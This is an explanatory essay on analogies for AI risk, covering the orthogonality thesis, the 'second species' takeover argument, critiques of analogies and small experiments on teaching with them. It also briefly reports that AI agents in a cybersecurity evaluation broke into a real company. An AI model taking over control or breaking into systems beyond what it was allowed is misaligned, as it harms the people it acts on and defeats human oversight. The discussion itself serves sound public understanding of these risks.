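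Suppose the apprentice always practises with unsalted stock and a small dish of salt, and every plate gets a better mark the more salt she uses. She might come to want good risotto or to want to use up the salt, and both aims earn the same marks. The owner discovers which aim she has when she moves to a kitchen with salted stock and a full jar. She will stop early if she wants good risotto, but keep adding salt if she wants to use it up.

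This version is also flawed, because the apprentice had wishes before her first day, while a model starts out as mostly random numbers and gets any aims it has from training. The story also suggests that every trained model has aims. An apprentice who only repeated memorised movements, without tasting anything or working towards a result, would correspond to a trained model that isn't a mesa-optimiser. An explainer should mention that possibility, because the story can't show which kind of model a company has trained.

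### Is "orthogonal" the right word?

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks orthogonality is a bad metaphor for how intelligence relates to goals. She also rejects the opposite view, that all sufficiently intelligent systems would end up with the same goals, which she calls diagonal. She expects systems' values to change as they become more intelligent but still differ from one another, and calls this relation oblique.

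She mainly argues against Eliezer Yudkowsky's thesis, which is stronger than Bostrom's. It holds that an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal. She gives several reasons to doubt it.

Learning changes the concepts in which a goal is stated. A medieval cook might aim to balance the four humours in her guests' bodies. If she learns modern physiology, she finds that there are no humours to balance. She might decide that she had wanted healthy guests all along, or happy ones, but her old aim doesn't determine which. Taylor doubts that any general method can satisfactorily carry old values over into a new understanding of the world.

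Thinking also tends to make values more consistent. A simple agent can't keep all its preferences consistent, while an intelligent one has reason to, because others can exploit someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. So some combinations of intelligence and values are more natural than others.

Taylor's argument about beliefs is less convincing. Suppose two cooks each bring a vegetarian dish to a party. One thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a vegetarian will come and values feeding that guest at 2. The other puts the chance at 10 percent and the value at 10. The product is 1 in both cases, so they make the same choice. Taylor reasons that if a change in beliefs can have the same effect as a change in values, and beliefs change with intelligence, then values probably depend on intelligence too. But the cooks' beliefs and values could still differ even if an onlooker can't tell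 them apart. Taylor also considers this argument weaker than her one about consistency.

Some replies to Taylor defend the weaker thesis. One commenter argues that an agent of any intelligence could, in principle, acquire any coherent goal whose concepts match reality closely enough. Another asks why goals should have to suit an agent's abilities, since people often want things they can't get. Taylor answers that some goals require the ability to understand them, so animals that can't do mathematics won't value its elegance. Bostrom's exception for very simple systems already covers such cases.

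The two sides are partly discussing different things. Each point on Bostrom's graph is a separate possible agent, like one of the 200 cooks, while many of Taylor's arguments are about a single agent becoming more intelligent, like one cook over a lifetime of learning. Both can be right, because a town could contain master cooks with every imaginable aim even if each of them had changed her aim while learning. Taylor finds it plausible that something like a paperclip-maximiser could exist, and she doesn't claim that superintelligent systems would be good. Her criticism therefore only slightly weakens Bostrom's sentence. It is a stronger objection to drawing intelligence as an axis, because a listener will imagine turning up the intelligence while the goal stays the same.

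"Oblique" is also a geometric word and has the same problem. Taylor roughly guesses that the relation is 3 degrees away from diagonal, though she admits she isn't sure what question this answers. A commenter guessed 60. There is no way to tell who is right because nobody has defined what to measure.

The forum post *Proposal* argues that people should stop describing abstract ideas in terms of distance, direction or dimension altogether, because they start to reason as if the ideas really had these properties. After about a week without such terms, its author was often using "uncorrelated" or "unrelated" in place of "orthogonal".

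Some people replying to *Proposal* object that spatial metaphors run so deep in human thought that giving them up would make thinking harder. That may be true, but it is a weak reason to use a word that a lay audience doesn't know. A more useful reply is that goals aren't a quantity. One cook can be more skilled than another, but a soup isn't more or less than a cake, so dishes don't form an axis. Someone else suggests having two agents rank the possible outcomes and counting the pairs they put in the same order. If a cook ranks soup above stew above cake, and her guest ranks soup above cake above stew, they agree on two of the three pairs. This measures how similar their goals are, though not how strongly either of them cares, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on it.

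For the thesis, "uncorrelated" is worse than "orthogonal" because it explicitly makes the claim about frequency that Bostrom didn't make. One commenter prefers "independent" but concedes that it could mean several things. A plain explanation can avoid all three words: "People could build a machine that is very good at achieving a useless or harmful goal. How likely that is depends on how they build and train it." Listeners who will read about the "orthogonality thesis" can learn the name afterwards.

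## Analogies for AI risk: explanation or argument

The orthogonality thesis allows for a very capable machine with a harmful goal, but it doesn't establish how likely one is. Speakers who think AI is dangerous often use another comparison to address that likelihood. The comparison may only help a listener understand a claim, or it may be her whole reason for believing it.

Take the sentence "AI might do more harm than good, like cigarettes." As an explanation, this tells the listener that a product can sell well and still leave people worse off. She can understand the claim perfectly and think it is false. The comparison becomes an argument when the speaker continues:

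1. Cigarettes do more harm than good, so the government is right to regulate them.
2. AI is like cigarettes in the ways that matter.
3. So the government should regulate AI.

An opponent can reject the first step or, more often, the second, for example by saying that cigarettes are addictive and AI isn't. The speaker could answer that regulation is justified when people can't meaningfully consent to a risk, whether or not addiction is involved. But then the speaker could argue directly that AI poses such a risk, without comparing it to cigarettes.

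A speaker can tell whether an analogy is an explanation or an argument by imagining the talk without it. The analogy is an explanation if removing it would only make the claim harder to picture. If removing it would also take away the listener's reason to agree, the analogy is an argument, and the speaker has to defend the second step.

### Chimpanzees, gorillas and people

In a passage of *Human Compatible* that Butterick quotes in *Domination*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking gorillas how they feel about their ancestors having given rise to humans. Gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines.

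Russell uses the gorillas to pose a question. A 2024 opinion piece in the Taipei Times tells the same story, then says, "The connection to AI should be obvious." In the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith says that when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk, he often uses a line such as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans," which he calls "very far from airtight logic".

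| Apes and people (source) | People and AI (target) |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzees or gorillas | People |
| People | AI systems much more intelligent than people |
| People decide what happens to the forest | AI systems decide what happens to the world |
| People's aims, which mostly leave apes out | The AI systems' aims |
| Hunger and the urge to reproduce | Nothing |
| Nothing | People train the AI, test it and decide whether to use it |

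The comparison invites the conclusion that AI will do to people what people did to the other apes. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls this the "second species" argument and spells out what it needs. Ngo defends a version in which, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of the following happen:

1. People build AIs much more intelligent than themselves.
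2. Those AIs are autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals conflict with what people want.
4. They gain control of humanity's future.

The ape analogy provides almost no evidence for the first three premises. That people are smarter than chimpanzees doesn't show that people can build something smarter still. People do pursue large-scale goals, but one species can't show that intelligence and such goals always go together. The last row of the table matters most for the third premise, because no chimpanzee ever had a say in what humans would want. Ngo's reason for expecting a conflict is that human desires are complicated and our tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. We can only check this by studying the tools.

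The comparison is most useful for the fourth premise because it describes a case where the more intelligent species did end up in control. But Ngo attributes that control to complex societies and advanced technology, and an unarmed person alone in a forest doesn't control any chimpanzees. So a speaker still has to explain how AI systems would come to work together and get equipment and money. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* also treats the step from greater intelligence to greater power as a separate part of the argument, then lists gaps in the argument as a whole.

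A made-up example shows how much the missing premises matter. If a listener gives each of the four premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. At 50 percent each, it is about 6 percent. The ape analogy doesn't help her judge which figure is closer to the truth.

Carlsmith himself concludes only that a second advanced species would be "scary". That follows much more easily, because a situation can be frightening and deserve investigation before anyone knows how it will turn out. He also regrets how much the story leaves out. A new kind of mind could call for curiosity and care as well as fear, and listeners who hear only about apes losing out to humans have no reason to consider that.

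### Barnett's objections

In 2024 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued against most analogies for AI risk. His ten examples included comparisons of AI to an alien species, an engineered virus, nuclear weapons and the sorcerer's apprentice. He complained that people constantly mistake such comparisons for arguments, and that speakers often intend this. He also thought the analogies leave listeners with a detailed but false picture of how AI will behave, even when the speaker never claims the picture is accurate.

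One of Barnett's examples comes from a podcast in which Ajeya Cotra compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming, but it could tear off someone's face when it grows up, however well its keepers treat it. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. He accepts the chimpanzee as an illustration that a friendly-looking AI *could* be dangerous, but he sees no reason to choose it over the dog when arguing that such an AI *probably* will be.

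Barnett makes the same complaint about the evolution analogy, which holds that evolution "selected" humans for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception, so training an AI for one thing may also produce a system that pursues another. He asks why speakers don't compare training to the way a person learns during her life. He cites Quintin Pope's objection that people today aren't prehistoric humans who were trained in one environment and then moved to another. Each person's brain learns afresh, so prehistoric and modern humans are more like two separate training runs. This is a good objection to using evolution as a model of how an AI will behave after its release. But as someone replying to Barnett pointed out, evolution is still a major source of evidence on how intelligence arises, and it would be odd to ignore it because it differs from training in some ways.

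Barnett does allow comparisons as evidence for estimating how often something happens, but only if the speaker looks for all the relevant cases. Someone reasoning from animals that people raise has to count dogs and horses as well as chimpanzees, and explain why AI belongs with any of them.

Barnett also thinks that people who worry about AI apply a double standard. They readily criticise the comparison of AI to Google Maps. Cotra, for instance, points out that engineers designed Google Maps and wrote code that determines what it does, and that nobody makes AI systems that way. Barnett agrees with her, but says the chimpanzee analogy should be judged just as strictly.

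The chimpanzee is a better analogy than Google Maps on Cotra's point, because its keepers didn't write its behaviour either. It is a worse analogy in another respect, because a young chimpanzee has inherited a wild animal's instincts before it meets a keeper, whereas a neural network starts from more or less random numbers and gets its tendencies from training. We can't learn from either comparison what tendencies training produces.

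Barnett then described the future he expects, in which AIs will be "born directly into our society", share many human concepts and provide friendship to hundreds of millions of people. A critic replied that this description makes readers think of children, who usually grow up well if they get plenty of affection, but gives no technical reason to expect the same of AI. Barnett answered that the description was deliberately evocative and that he had labelled it as such. His answer is fair, but the exchange also shows how hard it is to describe future AI without comparing it to something.

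### Byrnes's test

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks nobody can avoid analogies. If a speaker says "AI runs on computer chips," the listener understands it by recalling other things that run on chips, which helps her in some ways and misleads her in others. So Byrnes asks whether a speaker is using an analogy to make a specific point or only to create a mood.

In one of his examples, a speaker says that it is wonderful for millions of hobbyists to invent programming languages but not for them to invent viruses, and then explains why AI belongs with the viruses. The comparison is meant only to introduce a kind of technology that amateurs shouldn't experiment with freely, so it doesn't matter that AI can't infect people. Another participant in that discussion accepted narrow comparisons like this one but strongly opposed the general claim that governments should regulate AI the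 way they regulate pathogens, because that ignores everything specific to either.

Byrnes therefore refuses to say whether AI is, overall, more like aliens or more like pets. He mentions someone who compared language models to mattresses, and says it would be silly to reply that nobody can sleep on a language model. He thinks critics should discuss the speaker's point instead of objecting to the choice of comparison by itself.

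Barnett partly agreed. But in his experience, readers on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, object far more when he compares AI to domesticated animals than when he compares it to aliens. He found this irrational, since people have lived with domesticated animals for thousands of years and have never met an alien. Someone else defended the alien comparison, arguing that everyone knows how little we know about aliens, so it is unlikely to make anyone overconfident. Barnett replied that the word "alien" brings to mind Hollywood monsters bent on extermination. They disagreed about what the comparison makes listeners think, and neither offered any data.

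Byrnes's test is useful for speakers because they have to finish the sentence "AI is like a virus in that…". It protects listeners less, since they may remember a frightening image without the point it was meant to explain. Byrnes admits that even people with a valid point usually choose words that also set a helpful mood. The speaker therefore still needs to ask the listener what she understood from the comparison.

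Another commenter suggested replacing "must" with "may" in arguments by analogy. Such an argument assumes that two things alike in some ways *must* be alike in others, which doesn't follow. If the speaker says they *may* be alike in others, the analogy gives people something to investigate.

### Barak on parrots, paperclips and new species

The computer scientist Boaz Barak criticises analogies for AI in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory. He is equally suspicious of articles that say AI is nothing new because it is just like something else and of those that predict disaster on the same basis.

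The "stochastic parrot" analogy describes language models as systems that stitch together pieces of text they have seen, without reference to meaning. Barak accepts that training rewards a kind of parroting, but he shows that this is a poor guide to what a model can do. He compares two versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The smaller had a loss of 1.97 and the larger 1.73. For this kind of loss, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text is e to the power of minus the loss, which is 14 percent for the smaller version and 17.7 percent for the larger. The larger version was only slightly better at parroting, but it subtracted three-digit numbers with 94.2 percent accuracy, compared with 9.2 percent for the smaller one.

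He quite likes the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, because it gives a good intuition for the scenario it describes, but he doesn't think the scenario is likely. A listener should be able to treat any explanatory analogy this way.

Barak's reasons for doubting it depend partly on another analogy. People have learned not to stake everything on one aim, he writes, and smarter AIs would know this too. But people spread their investments because they don't know which will do well, and they can still want only money. A paperclip maximiser might likewise build several kinds of factory and still have paperclips as its only goal. Barak also suspects that more intelligent systems have a greater variety of competing goals, which is a better objection because people could test it on real systems.

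In the King Midas comparison, an AI grants a wish literally, with terrible results. Barak replies that optimising the wrong thing too hard is a familiar problem in machine learning, with known solutions such as stopping training early. Those solutions work because developers can check the model on examples they kept out of training. They help less when nobody can measure what people really wanted, which is the case that worries people who tell the Midas story.

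Barak makes two objections to the "new species" comparison. The first is that it doesn't follow that most powerful AIs will resemble individual creatures with their own goals, though he doesn't doubt that somebody will eventually build one that does. The second is that the comparison treats intelligence as a single quantity. Humans may be better than chimpanzees at every intellectual task, but two mathematicians often have different strengths that nobody can rank, and an AI's skills needn't improve together as our ancestors' did. Barak expected a long period in which people and AIs would be better at different things. How long it lasts depends on how fast AI improves at each skill, which can't be inferred from facts about chimpanzees.

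His advice is close to Byrnes's. A writer should say "This aspect of AI is like X," or name the type of system and how people use it, rather than say "AI is like X."

### The case for plain talk

*Too Many Metaphors*, a LessWrong post by someone who had spent a few months studying AI safety for a research project, argues that speakers should rely much less on comparisons. It discusses a four-hour debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the scientist Stephen Wolfram, in which Yudkowsky repeatedly compared advanced AI to the European settlers of America, who killed Native Americans in pursuit of gold. The author accepts the parallel but thinks it hid the reasoning. Other members of the project, who knew less about the subject, often cited such comparisons as a reason to dismiss AI risk altogether.

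The post recommends explaining the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence directly. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals call for some of the same steps, such as gathering resources.

Commenters on the post found problems with this advice. Its author had written that the "utility functions" of current AI systems don't treat humans as morally valuable. One commenter replied that current systems don't have utility functions in the technical sense, so experts would reject the argument, and that laypeople would reject it too because they don't know the term. The author agreed and suggested saying instead that developers don't necessarily train AI systems to pursue goals that treat humans as morally valuable. Literal language can therefore also mislead if the speaker uses a technical term loosely.

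Another commenter said that ideas such as optimisation and orthogonality had been completely new and very hard, and that metaphors and parables had helped a lot. A third thought the post underestimated how hard these ideas are to explain. After more than a year of studying the subject, this commenter couldn't get the point across even to friends in a university IT faculty.

The author's own experience is the best evidence against a strict version of the advice. They first explained the danger to their father in terms of misaligned goals and the limits of current methods, and he concluded that it is risky to give powerful tools to people with bad values. The author then said that someone building a highway through an anthill doesn't hate the ants but just doesn't care about them. This helped because the father had assumed that harm requires a malicious person, and the anthill is a clear counterexample.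 But the analogy gives no reason to think that AI systems *will* be indifferent to people. It also leaves out that people, unlike the ants, get to train the system that might harm them.

The author now thinks analogies work when they support a precise idea, but not when they replace it. This view differs little from Byrnes's, except on how often speakers succeed in using analogies that way.

### Toasters, calculators and autocomplete

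Reassuring comparisons need the same treatment. Some of them are arguments, and they lack premises too.

| Comparison | What it can explain | Conclusion it invites | What would also have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chimpanzee raised by people | A mind can seem friendly and still be dangerous | AI will turn on its makers | Training produces good behaviour only while someone is checking |
| A golden retriever | People can shape another mind so that it is safe to live with | Trained AI will be friendly | Training produces friendliness that lasts in new situations |
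| A calculator | A machine can beat people at something and threaten nobody | Superhuman AI will be harmless | AI shares whatever makes a calculator harmless |
| A toaster or Google Maps | People safely use many machines that their makers designed | People will keep control of AI | Engineers determine what an AI does as fully as they do with a toaster |
| Autocomplete | Language models learn by predicting text | AI can't do anything serious | Learning from text prediction keeps a system's abilities small |

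Russell mocks the argument that because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, superhuman AI is nothing to worry about. Calculators are a counterexample to the claim that any machine better than people at something will take over, but hardly anyone believes that claim. A calculator does one thing, and only when somebody presses a key, while AI companies are building agents that carry out long series of steps and use other software.

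Cotra's objection to the Google Maps comparison also applies to the toaster comparison. The objection removes a reason to feel safe but doesn't add a reason for alarm, because something nobody designed in detail may still turn out harmless. Barnett adds that well-informed optimists don't rely on the Google Maps comparison, so refuting it doesn't answer them. Byrnes replies that the comparison wasn't a caricature, since a colleague of Cotra's had seriously proposed it in 2012.

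Autocomplete is the most accurate of the reassuring comparisons, because a language model's training begins with predicting the next piece of text. But the comparison is reassuring only if the model is "just" autocomplete. Barak notes that the first version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, also began by predicting human moves, then improved by playing against itself until it surpassed human players. Carlsmith observes that people who call a system "just" software or statistics are often expressing boredom with it rather than reporting a discovery about what it is.

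An analogy can also work well, for either side, as a counterexample to a general rule. *Ontologies of the Artificial* quotes a book on superintelligence as saying that training an AI to predict what friendly people say "need not make it friendly", just as an actor who learns to imitate drunks doesn't get drunk. The paper objects that the book never specifies how similar an AI and an actor would have to be. They don't have to be very similar to support this modest claim, because one sober actor is enough to refute the rule that whoever imitates a trait acquires it. But the objection holds against any stronger claim, because some people do become more cheerful by acting cheerful, and the analogy doesn't show whether an AI would resemble them or the actor.

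### Collections for communicators

Several people have collected AI analogies for others to use or criticise. One collection is an "analogy bank", a spreadsheet where anyone can submit analogies and points for and against them. Each entry has the form "A is like B in that C", so contributors must state what the two things have in common. The cigarette example comes from the post that introduced the bank. The post also relays advice to use many analogies, which shows listeners that the argument doesn't depend on any one of them.

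The bank's compiler examines analogies that express scepticism about AI risk more closely than others, because many of them seem poor or insincere. This is the double standard Barnett complained about. A speaker who uses the bank should examine the alarming entries just as closely.

Kevin Kohler's *Analysis of key AI analogies* (2024) covers only seven analogies: aliens, the brain, climate change, electricity, the Industrial Revolution, the neocortex and nuclear fission. For each, Kohler lists similarities and differences and usually names prominent people who have used it. The differences are more useful than the similarities. For example, a patient might sensibly want a second opinion from a different AI doctor, but no hospital would rerun a medical device on electricity from a different power plant to see whether the result changed.

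Some of the similarities are less well supported. Kohler writes that technologically mature aliens would probably be digital beings who need power grids and data centres. Nobody knows whether this is true, so using the comparison means explaining one unknown with another.

Kohler also shows that people can be wrong about the event an analogy draws on. In a popular story about the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to keep their results secret, and Germany's nuclear programme chose the wrong material as a result. According to Kohler, a German scientist had found the error and told the army, which chose the material mainly for economic reasons. A reader commented that a recent essay on AI had used the story to argue for secrecy.

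The largest of these collections is Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (2023), a review for LawAI, a legal research group. Maas sorts 55 analogies by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how people use it, or its side effects. He notes what each one leads policymakers to pay attention to. If they think of AI as a tool, they ask whether it is reliable. If they think of it as an animal, they ask who is liable for what it does and whether it deserves protection. If they think of it as autocomplete, they ask about bias and the limits of imitation.

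Maas doesn't rank the analogies, because each may suit a different purpose. He warns that choosing one hides the alternatives, and that a bad one can lead to ineffective or dangerous laws once established. In court, people often use analogies as arguments, since judges try to treat like cases alike. If an American court decides that a chatbot is like a search engine, the company behind it may have some protection from lawsuits over false statements, but the company may be responsible for those statements if the court decides that the chatbot creates its own content.

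Collections of metaphors also go out of date. The blog Making Science Public (2025) listed AI metaphors in August 2024, when most of them expressed wonder or usefulness. Little more than a year later, it found that the metaphors in use had already changed.

### Using a real incident instead

A speaker who wants to show that AI systems can cause trouble may no longer need analogies about apes or anthills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a real company, in July.

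An incident like this is an example rather than an analogy, so the listener can look up what happened and doesn't have to accept that AI resembles anything else. It is better evidence than any comparison that such a thing can happen, because it has already happened. It also meets the request in *Too Many Metaphors* for concrete cases instead of abstract scenarios.

It is much weaker evidence of how often such things happen. Barnett's objection to Cotra's choice of the chimpanzee also applies to a speaker who picks the most dramatic incident. Estimating a rate requires also counting the evaluations in which nothing went wrong.

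The incident also becomes an analogy again when the speaker uses it to predict what far more capable systems will do. Byrnes notes that the AI that people fear may or may not work like today's language models, and that many people treat the resemblance as obvious when it is only a hypothesis. One of Barnett's critics thought the most natural comparisons need the most care because they make people overconfident. Today's AI is the most natural comparison for future AI, and it can mislead listeners into assuming either that future systems will misbehave in the same way or that the fixes that worked on this system will work on them.

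## Whether analogies improve understanding: the experiments

People who argue about analogies for AI risk mostly rely on anecdotes, such as the father who understood the danger once he heard about the anthill. A few researchers have tested how people learn AI concepts, or use an AI system's advice, with and without analogies. Most experiments found no clear difference in what people understood, but most were also too small to detect a useful difference. In some, people who got the analogies felt they had learned more even though their test scores were no better.

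### Five theses from Delft

In June 2025, five students at Delft University of Technology finished bachelor's theses on analogies for machine learning, the branch of AI in which a computer fits a model to examples. They had the same supervisors and used much the same method. Each prepared analogies for several concepts, asked people who had taken a machine-learning course to rate them, and tested some of the best-rated ones on students who hadn't.

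Koppelaar, who wrote the Geiger-counter analogy, covered gradient descent. Özmen's *Analogies for Machine Learning Loss Functions* (2025) covered different ways of calculating a loss. Cristescu's *Conceptual Bridges in Machine Learning* (2025) explained multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network. Ruijgrok's *How to Teach Unsupervised Machine Learning with Analogies* (2025) covered methods that look for groups in unlabelled data. Nasse's *Domain Specificity in Supervised Machine Learning Analogies* (2025) compared everyday analogies with ones from video games.

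In the table, a gain is the percentage of right answers after the explanation minus the percentage before it.

| Thesis | Participants | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koppelaar | 15 first-year computer science students | 7 with analogies, 8 without | Gains with and without analogies: loss function 43 and 38, gradient descent 14 and 38 |
| Özmen | 22 first-year computer science students | 10 with, 12 without | Mean squared error 20 and 25, reconstruction error 20 and 25, Manhattan distance 23 and 54 |
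| Cristescu | 23 novices, 15 with a computer science background | 11 with, 12 without | Learning rate 27 and 17, early stopping 27 and 0, hidden layers 36 and 33, bias 27 and 67 |
| Ruijgrok | 38 first-year computer science students | 18 with, 20 without | Clustering 50 and 38, K-means 53 and 63, complete linkage 72 and 48 |
| Nasse | 24 first-year computer science students | 10 with gaming analogies, 14 with everyday ones | 43 and 44 percent of answers right |

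None of the five found a statistically significant difference. The first four theses contain 12 comparisons between an explanation with an analogy and one without. The analogy group gained more in six and less in the other six. In a crude average over the four theses, weighted by participants, the analogy groups were about one percentage point behind.

### Koppelaar's experiment

Koppelaar's raters were a lecturer or professor, someone who had passed a master's course, three teaching assistants and ten people who had passed a bachelor's course. They scored six analogies from 1 to 3 on the usual criteria of coverage, mapping strength and metaphoricity. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, ranged from −0.233 to 0.111, roughly the level expected by chance.

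The negative values, which Koppelaar reads as systematic disagreement, could easily be noise, because some analogies had only three raters and each rater gave an analogy only three scores. Alpha can also mislead when nearly all the scores are high, as with *ANVIL*. Every rater gave Özmen's analogy for Manhattan distance the top mark, so Özmen couldn't calculate an alpha for it. Nasse's analogy about guessing a Pokémon's type also got only top marks, and Nasse reports its alpha as a perfect 1.

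All five theses report low agreement for most of their analogies. This is weaker evidence than five independent studies would provide, because the theses seem to describe the same 15 raters. According to Özmen, the analogies were all in one shared questionnaire.

For the student test, Koppelaar picked the analogies for the loss function and gradient descent. Each student answered a multiple-choice question, read a textbook definition and answered a second question on the same concept. Seven of the 15 students got the analogy along with the definition. All the questions had an "I don't know" option to discourage guessing.

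| Right answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loss function, with analogy | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Loss function, definition only | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Gradient descent, with analogy | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Gradient descent, definition only | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

These counts come from the individual answers in the thesis's appendix. The main text gives the average gains for gradient descent as 0.75 and 0.571, but those are the shares of students who got the second question right. The actual gains were 0.375 without the analogy and 0.143 with it. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion, because the difference is far from significant either way.

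Students also rated how engaging the material was. Those given analogies rated it slightly higher for attention, confidence and satisfaction and slightly lower for relevance, but again none of the differences was significant.

The analogy had little chance to help with the last question, which was why gradient descent changes the parameters in the negative direction of the gradient. The right answer was that this reduces the loss. Everyone had just read a definition that began with the statement that moving in the direction of the negative gradient decreases the function, so a student could match the words without picturing anything. A question about walking too far before measuring again would have better tested what the analogy adds.

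### Why 15 students are too few

Even if all seven students with the analogy had got the last question right, compared with half of the eight without it, Koppelaar would have had to report no significant difference. On Fisher's exact test, a standard test for such small counts, a split at least this unlikely would occur 7.7 percent of the time if the analogy had no effect, which is above the usual 5 percent cut-off.

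The results are too imprecise to show whether analogies helped or hurt. On the loss function, students with the analogy gained 5 percentage points more than those without it. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 53 points worse to 64 points better.

A useful effect would probably be much smaller than that. If a plain explanation gets half of its readers to the right answer and an analogy raises this to 70 percent, most teachers would be delighted. An experiment needs roughly 90 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement. The four theses that compared analogies with no analogies had 98 participants in total and tested 12 different analogies. Even their combined average is probably compatible with a true effect of ten points or more in either direction.

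Koppelaar rightly concludes that it is unclear whether the analogies help. Ruijgrok suggests in the abstract that analogies are more effective than generic explanations, but later acknowledges that none of the thesis's results was significant. Nasse suggests that a good analogy from any familiar subject works about equally well. But the experiment had only 24 participants, so it could have missed a real difference between gaming and everyday analogies. It also had no group that got no analogy, so it can't show that either kind worked.

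### What the other theses tested

Two of Cristescu's analogies are familiar. One compares the learning rate to a hiker's stride, and the other compares overfitting to memorising the answers to a practice exam. Both did slightly better than the definition alone. The number of right answers rose by three among the 11 people given the exam analogy and did not rise among the 12 given only the definition. This is encouraging, but such a small difference could easily be due to chance.

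The result closest to significance in Cristescu's thesis favored the group without the analogy. In a neural network, a bias is a fixed amount added to a unit's input, like the 10 minutes in the takeaway restaurant's rule. Cristescu compared it to a thermostat's baseline setting. The number of right answers rose by three among the 11 people with this analogy and by eight among the 12 without it. One possible reason is that a thermostat brings a room to its setting, whereas a bias only adds to the input. The thesis didn't test this explanation, and the difference may be due to chance.

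Ruijgrok's analogy for K-means clustering leaves out one of the method's two steps. K-means assigns each data point to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps. In the analogy, students in a library join the nearest table, and the tables stay where they are. The learning goal behind Ruijgrok's test covers only the assignment step, so students might do well on the test while believing that the centres never move.

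Nasse changed the wording of the questions to suit each analogy. Students who had read about a game that places players in skill tiers answered questions about that game, while others answered questions about a doctor comparing patients. This makes the two groups harder to compare. A student could also do well by understanding the game without knowing how the computer sorts anything else.

Özmen's largest difference, on Manhattan distance, is probably due largely to what the groups knew at the start. Six of the 10 students in the analogy group already knew the answer before reading anything, so the group could gain at most 40 percentage points. In the other group, seven of the 12 students first answered "I don't know", and six of those seven then got the second question right. The significance tests also contain an error. The test statistic can't exceed the product of the two group sizes,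 120, but the thesis gives values of about 174.

Experiments on other computing topics have been more favourable to analogies. Özmen describes one by Saxena and colleagues, in which students learned more from a lecture on how a computer schedules its tasks when the lecturer used analogies. Ruijgrok points out that the experiment involved a single class, one instructor and two topics. Özmen also cites a 2016 study of introductory computing that found a short-term benefit but no conclusive evidence of a long-term one. All the Delft theses tested students immediately after they read the explanation, so they don't show what people remember a week later.

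### Analogies from an AI tutor

The analogies may also have failed to help because they weren't very good. Özmen, Cristescu and Ruijgrok had ChatGPT write theirs, and Nasse used it for help. Ruijgrok cites *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025) for the view that such analogies can be effective if a teacher or expert reviews them. Barakat and Kochmar write that language models still struggle to write analogies as good as people's. But Koppelaar wrote every analogy by hand and got no clearer result.

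Ye and Wu (2025), in *Can LLMs Teach Human Learners to Understand Concepts Through Analogies?*, are more optimistic. They used a language model as a tutor. It first wrote analogies for a concept and adapted them to a learner's profile. The learner then worked through the analogies and answered multiple-choice questions. Ye and Wu report greater engagement and "a notable improvement in comprehension", which they call an initial finding. They don't quantify the improvement in their abstract.

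Their design allows for both real learners and simulated ones, which are computer programs that play students. If a program answers more questions correctly after reading an analogy, the extra text helped the program. But a person might get bored, misremember the mapping or know nothing about the source, and a simulation may not reproduce any of that. So results from simulated learners don't settle whether an AI tutor's analogies help a layperson.

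### Feeling that one understands

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Personalized Analogies to Foster AI Literacy in Adult Novices*, ran the clearest test of whether an analogy improves understanding or only makes people feel they understand. They recruited 60 adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The participants learned about linear regression, which fits rules like the takeaway restaurant's, and convolutional neural networks, which are often used to recognise images. One group read standard course material, and the other read explanations with analogies that GPT-4, a language model, had tailored to each person's interests and prior knowledge.

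Both groups improved by almost the same amount on a multiple-choice quiz, 2.64 points with the standard material and 2.56 with the personalised analogies. But participants given personalised analogies were significantly more likely to say that they had grasped the concepts quickly, could explain them to someone else and could recall them. They also found the material more enjoyable, satisfying and interesting.

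The analogies made people feel more capable but didn't raise their quiz scores. Cao and colleagues still conclude that the analogies led to better learning outcomes, based partly on "retention". But the retention comparison they report uses people's agreement that they could still recall the concepts, and nobody tested them again later.

The participants also explained the concepts in their own words, and there the picture is more favourable to the analogies. Average scores before and after the lesson were:

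| Criterion | Standard material | Personalised analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.92 to 1.99 | 1.05 to 2.81 |
| Application | 0.24 to 0.96 | 0.20 to 2.04 |
| Accuracy | 1.02 to 2.06 | 1.00 to 1.87 |

People with personalised analogies improved more in understanding and in applying the ideas, but slightly less in accuracy. An analogy may give people something to say but also bring in a few features that don't belong to the target. This explanation is only a guess, because Cao and colleagues don't report whether the differences were significant. Participants who repeated an analogy about their own hobby may also have revealed their group to the scorers.

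The standard material included generic analogies from a free online course, although Cao and colleagues often call it "plain explanations". The experiment therefore compares personalised analogies with generic ones, and it can't show whether either is better than no analogy. People may also have enjoyed the personalised version because it was about something they liked.

The Delft theses show a faint version of the same pattern. Participants who were given analogies reported more confidence than those who weren't in Koppelaar's, Cristescu's and Ruijgrok's experiments, but less in Özmen's, and none of these differences was significant. In Cristescu's experiment, participants with analogies rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for those without, but they didn't learn measurably more.

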